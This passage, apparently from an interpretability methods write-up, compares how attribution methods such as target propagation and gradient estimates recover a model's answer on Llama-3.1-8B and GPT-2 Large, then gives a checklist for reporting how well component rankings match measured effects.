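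Recovery curves, which show the model's performance as components are restored in ranked order, test joint effects directly, but summarising them in one number can also mislead. On Llama-3.1-8B's name task, target propagation had a lower combined score than activation size, yet it recovered the answer with far fewer components. It raised the answer's probability above 140% of the original value, before restoring components that oppose the answer lowered it. On GPT-2 Large, gradient estimates had the larger area under the recovery curve, but target propagation again recovered the answer with fewer components. Someone looking for a small circuit should compare the curves at small sizes.

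### A reporting checklist

- Give the number of components, their type, and how many have effects clearly distinguishable from zero.
- Plot the score against the measured effect, with colours for depth.
- Report the correlation over all components and within layers or groups of layers.
- Say whether the ranking uses signed or absolute values, and whether averaging came before or after ranking.
- Report Pearson and a rank correlation together, with and without the largest component.
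- Add one measure that fits the intended use, and give its value for a random ranking.
- Estimate the reliability of both rankings from separate halves of the prompts.
- Calculate confidence intervals by resampling prompts, and show the result for each model.
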